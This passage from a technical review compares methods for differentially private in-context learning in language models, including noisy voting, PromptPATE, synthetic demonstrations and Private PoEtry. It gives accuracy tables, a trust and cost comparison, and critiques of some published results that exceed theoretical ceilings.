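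As with DP-MTV, noise sometimes seems to help. MAUVE can rise as $\varepsilon$ falls from high values, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that the noise makes the text more varied. But EPSVec draws its noise only once, so the same noise applies to every text.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues designed EPSVec's vectors to retain facts about the whole dataset, such as its style and mixture of topics, and the steered model reproduces them. If a third of a company's private complaints concern one faulty product, good synthetic complaints will show that pattern. As with the clinic's eczema patients, differential privacy does not count this as a leak, so a company that wants to hide the pattern needs a different kind of protection. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not report a membership attack, so the evidence that individual complaints stay hidden is the mathematical proof of differential privacy.

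### Noisy votes

Methods that keep the examples as text do not need access to activations. In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023) give a model the same question in several prompts, each with different private examples. For classification, they count the answers for each label, add Gaussian noise to each count, and return the label with the highest noisy count. One example can change only one answer, so the noise can hide its influence if the other prompts mostly agree.

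In the main experiments, the service has to answer 10,000 questions, using ten prompts with four examples each for every question. The privacy loss stays manageable because the 40 examples are drawn at random for each question from up to 8,000, so each example is used for about 50 questions. At $\varepsilon = 3$, accuracy on film-review sentiment was 95.8%, the same as without privacy protection.

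Longer answers are harder to vote on, because two prompts rarely produce the same paragraph. Voting on each token would solve this, but the privacy loss would grow with the length of the answer. Wu and colleagues instead count the words that appear in the different answers, choose frequent ones privately, and ask the model to write an answer from them.

Joo and colleagues use public data to improve this approach. They group the answers by meaning, add noise to the groups, and have the model choose from public answers in the largest groups. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers to patients' medical questions 2.82 out of 5 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The private examples added little, since a prompt with four public examples from a different website and no private data scored 2.75 and did better on two of the three measures of overlap with doctors' real answers.

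Another weakness is that randomly chosen examples may be irrelevant to the question. In *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot instead retrieve the examples most similar to it and track each one's privacy budget separately. Once an example has used up its budget, the service stops using it. In their classification tests, each example could be used for only one question, so at 40 examples per question, a collection of 8,000 would last for 200 questions. They also test on invoices, but convert the images to text first.

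### Private examples that a service can reuse

*Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptPATE, which uses noisy votes to label a few public sentences. The service can then use the labelled sentences as an ordinary prompt for any number of questions without consulting the private examples again, so the voting causes privacy loss only once. With GPT-3, this gave 92.7% accuracy on film-review sentiment at $\varepsilon = 0.147$, compared with 95.2% without protection. The method requires suitable public inputs, which may be hard to find for rare diseases or a company's internal documents.

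Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, write new demonstrations instead. Several prompts with different private examples each predict the next token. The software averages the predictions, adds noise, picks a token and repeats. To keep the noise from selecting an absurd word, it can consider only tokens that the model finds likely without any private data. These are the accuracies for GPT-3 Babbage with four demonstrations, in percent:

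| | News topics | Encyclopedia topics | Question types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No demonstrations | 47.9 | 30.4 | 35.4 |
| Demonstrations written without private data | 68.0 | 60.4 | 45.7 |
| Private synthetic demonstrations, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 64.1 | 81.2 | 50.7 |
| Without protection | 69.3 | 82.3 | 50.6 |

The second row is a control that DP-MTV lacks. On news, a model that invented its own demonstrations did better than one using demonstrations based on private articles, so the articles were unnecessary. On encyclopedia topics, the private data added more than 20 points. The privacy guarantee is weaker than it looks because Tang and colleagues set $\delta$ to one over the number of records. When they lower $\delta$ for the news dataset to a tenth of that, $\varepsilon$ rises from 1 to 1.9.

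A simpler approach protects only the labels. *Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning (2024)* randomly changes some labels before they enter the prompt. With four possible labels and $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard procedure keeps the true label 48% of the time and otherwise replaces it with one of the other three. The owner doesn't have to trust anyone with the true labels, but the rest of each example stays readable. The method might therefore suit a survey where only the answers are sensitive, but not a set of medical photographs, where the images themselves need protection.

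### Private PoEtry and images

A vote ignores how confident the model was. Private PoEtry, by Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, uses the probabilities instead. It puts each example in its own prompt, takes the logarithm of the probability of every possible answer, and limits it to the range from $-\gamma$ to 0. If $u_j(y)$ is the limited value for answer $y$ from prompt $j$, the method adds up the values from all $K$ prompts and draws an answer with probability

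$$P(y) \propto \exp\left( \frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma} \sum_{j=1}^{K} u_j(y) \right).$$

The published definition sets values below $-\gamma$ to 0, which would give the least likely answers the highest score. The 0 is presumably a misprint for $-\gamma$.

Using Qwen3-4B with eight examples and $\varepsilon = 4$, the method classified 86.3% of news articles correctly, compared with 65.5% for noisy voting and 87.5% without protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it also reduced the AUC of a membership attack on mathematics problems from 94% to 54%. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would give 50%.

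Romijnders and colleagues also tested images. A model is given photographs with invented names such as "dax" and "blicket" and has to choose the name of a new photograph from five options. Because the names are invented, the model can learn them only from the examples. Each prompt contains two examples, so $K$ is half the number of examples. The formula sets a ceiling on accuracy, because the right name can be at most $e^{K\varepsilon/2}$ times as likely as any other. The last row of the table gives this ceiling for $\varepsilon = 1$.

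| Accuracy (%) | 4 examples | 8 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no protection | 89.0 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, noisy voting | 28.8 | 39.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Private PoEtry | 35.1 | 53.7 | 78.7 |
| InternVL3.5, Private PoEtry | 67.8 | 88.5 | 96.5 |
| Highest possible for Private PoEtry | 40.5 | 64.9 | 97.4 |

The Qwen2.5-VL results stay below the ceiling, but two of the three InternVL3.5 results are far above it. With four examples, 67.8% would be too high even if each example had its own prompt. Those runs must have differed from the published method, perhaps by using less noise. The appendix also gives 77.6% for Qwen2.5-VL with eight examples, which is above the ceiling and conflicts with the main result of 53.7%.

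Despite these problems, Private PoEtry weakens DP-MTV's claim to be first. Ngong and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no earlier work on differentially private in-context learning for multimodal data, but Private PoEtry had appeared a month before, with private learning from up to 20 image examples. DP-MTV's narrower claim, to be the first such method for hundreds of examples, still stands.

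### Trust and cost

The comparison below includes DP-MTV. "Owner" means the organisation that holds the private data.

| Method | Who sees the real examples | What the noise protects | When privacy loss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MTV | Owner | One example | Once |
| PrivSV | Owner | The vector, depending on distance | Once, plus training |
| EPSVec | Owner | One text | Once |
| Randomised labels | Model provider, except for true labels | Labels only | Once |
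| Synthetic demonstrations | Provider of the model that writes them | One example | Once |
| PromptPATE | Provider of the model that votes | One example | Once |
| Noisy voting | Model provider, at every question | One example | Every question |
| Private PoEtry | Model provider, at every question | One example | Every token of every answer |

An owner who runs an open model doesn't have to trust an outside provider with the examples. With a commercial model, noisy voting hides the examples from the people who ask questions, but the provider still sees them. Tang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a trusted open model writes the synthetic demonstrations and a commercial model uses them.

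The last column matters most for a service with many users. The $\varepsilon$ of 1 in the image tests for Private PoEtry covers a single one-word answer. Suppose a service uses the same 20 photographs to answer 1,000 questions and wants a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the composition formula that Romijnders and colleagues use leaves an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.006 for each answer. The right name could then be at most 3% more likely than any other, and accuracy could not exceed 20.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. DP-MTV's $\varepsilon$ covers all 1,000 answers together.

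Methods that lose some privacy with each answer have an advantage when there are few questions, because the service can choose examples that fit each one. A vector or a fixed set of synthetic demonstrations has to serve every question, including the rare ones. Per-question methods can also be much faster to set up. On one graphics card, Private PoEtry took 0.8 hours to answer 2,500 questions about news with 25 examples, while the synthetic method took 6.1 hours. But those 2,500 answers each had an $\varepsilon$ of 4, whereas the service could have reused the synthetic demonstrations for any number of further questions without additional privacy loss.
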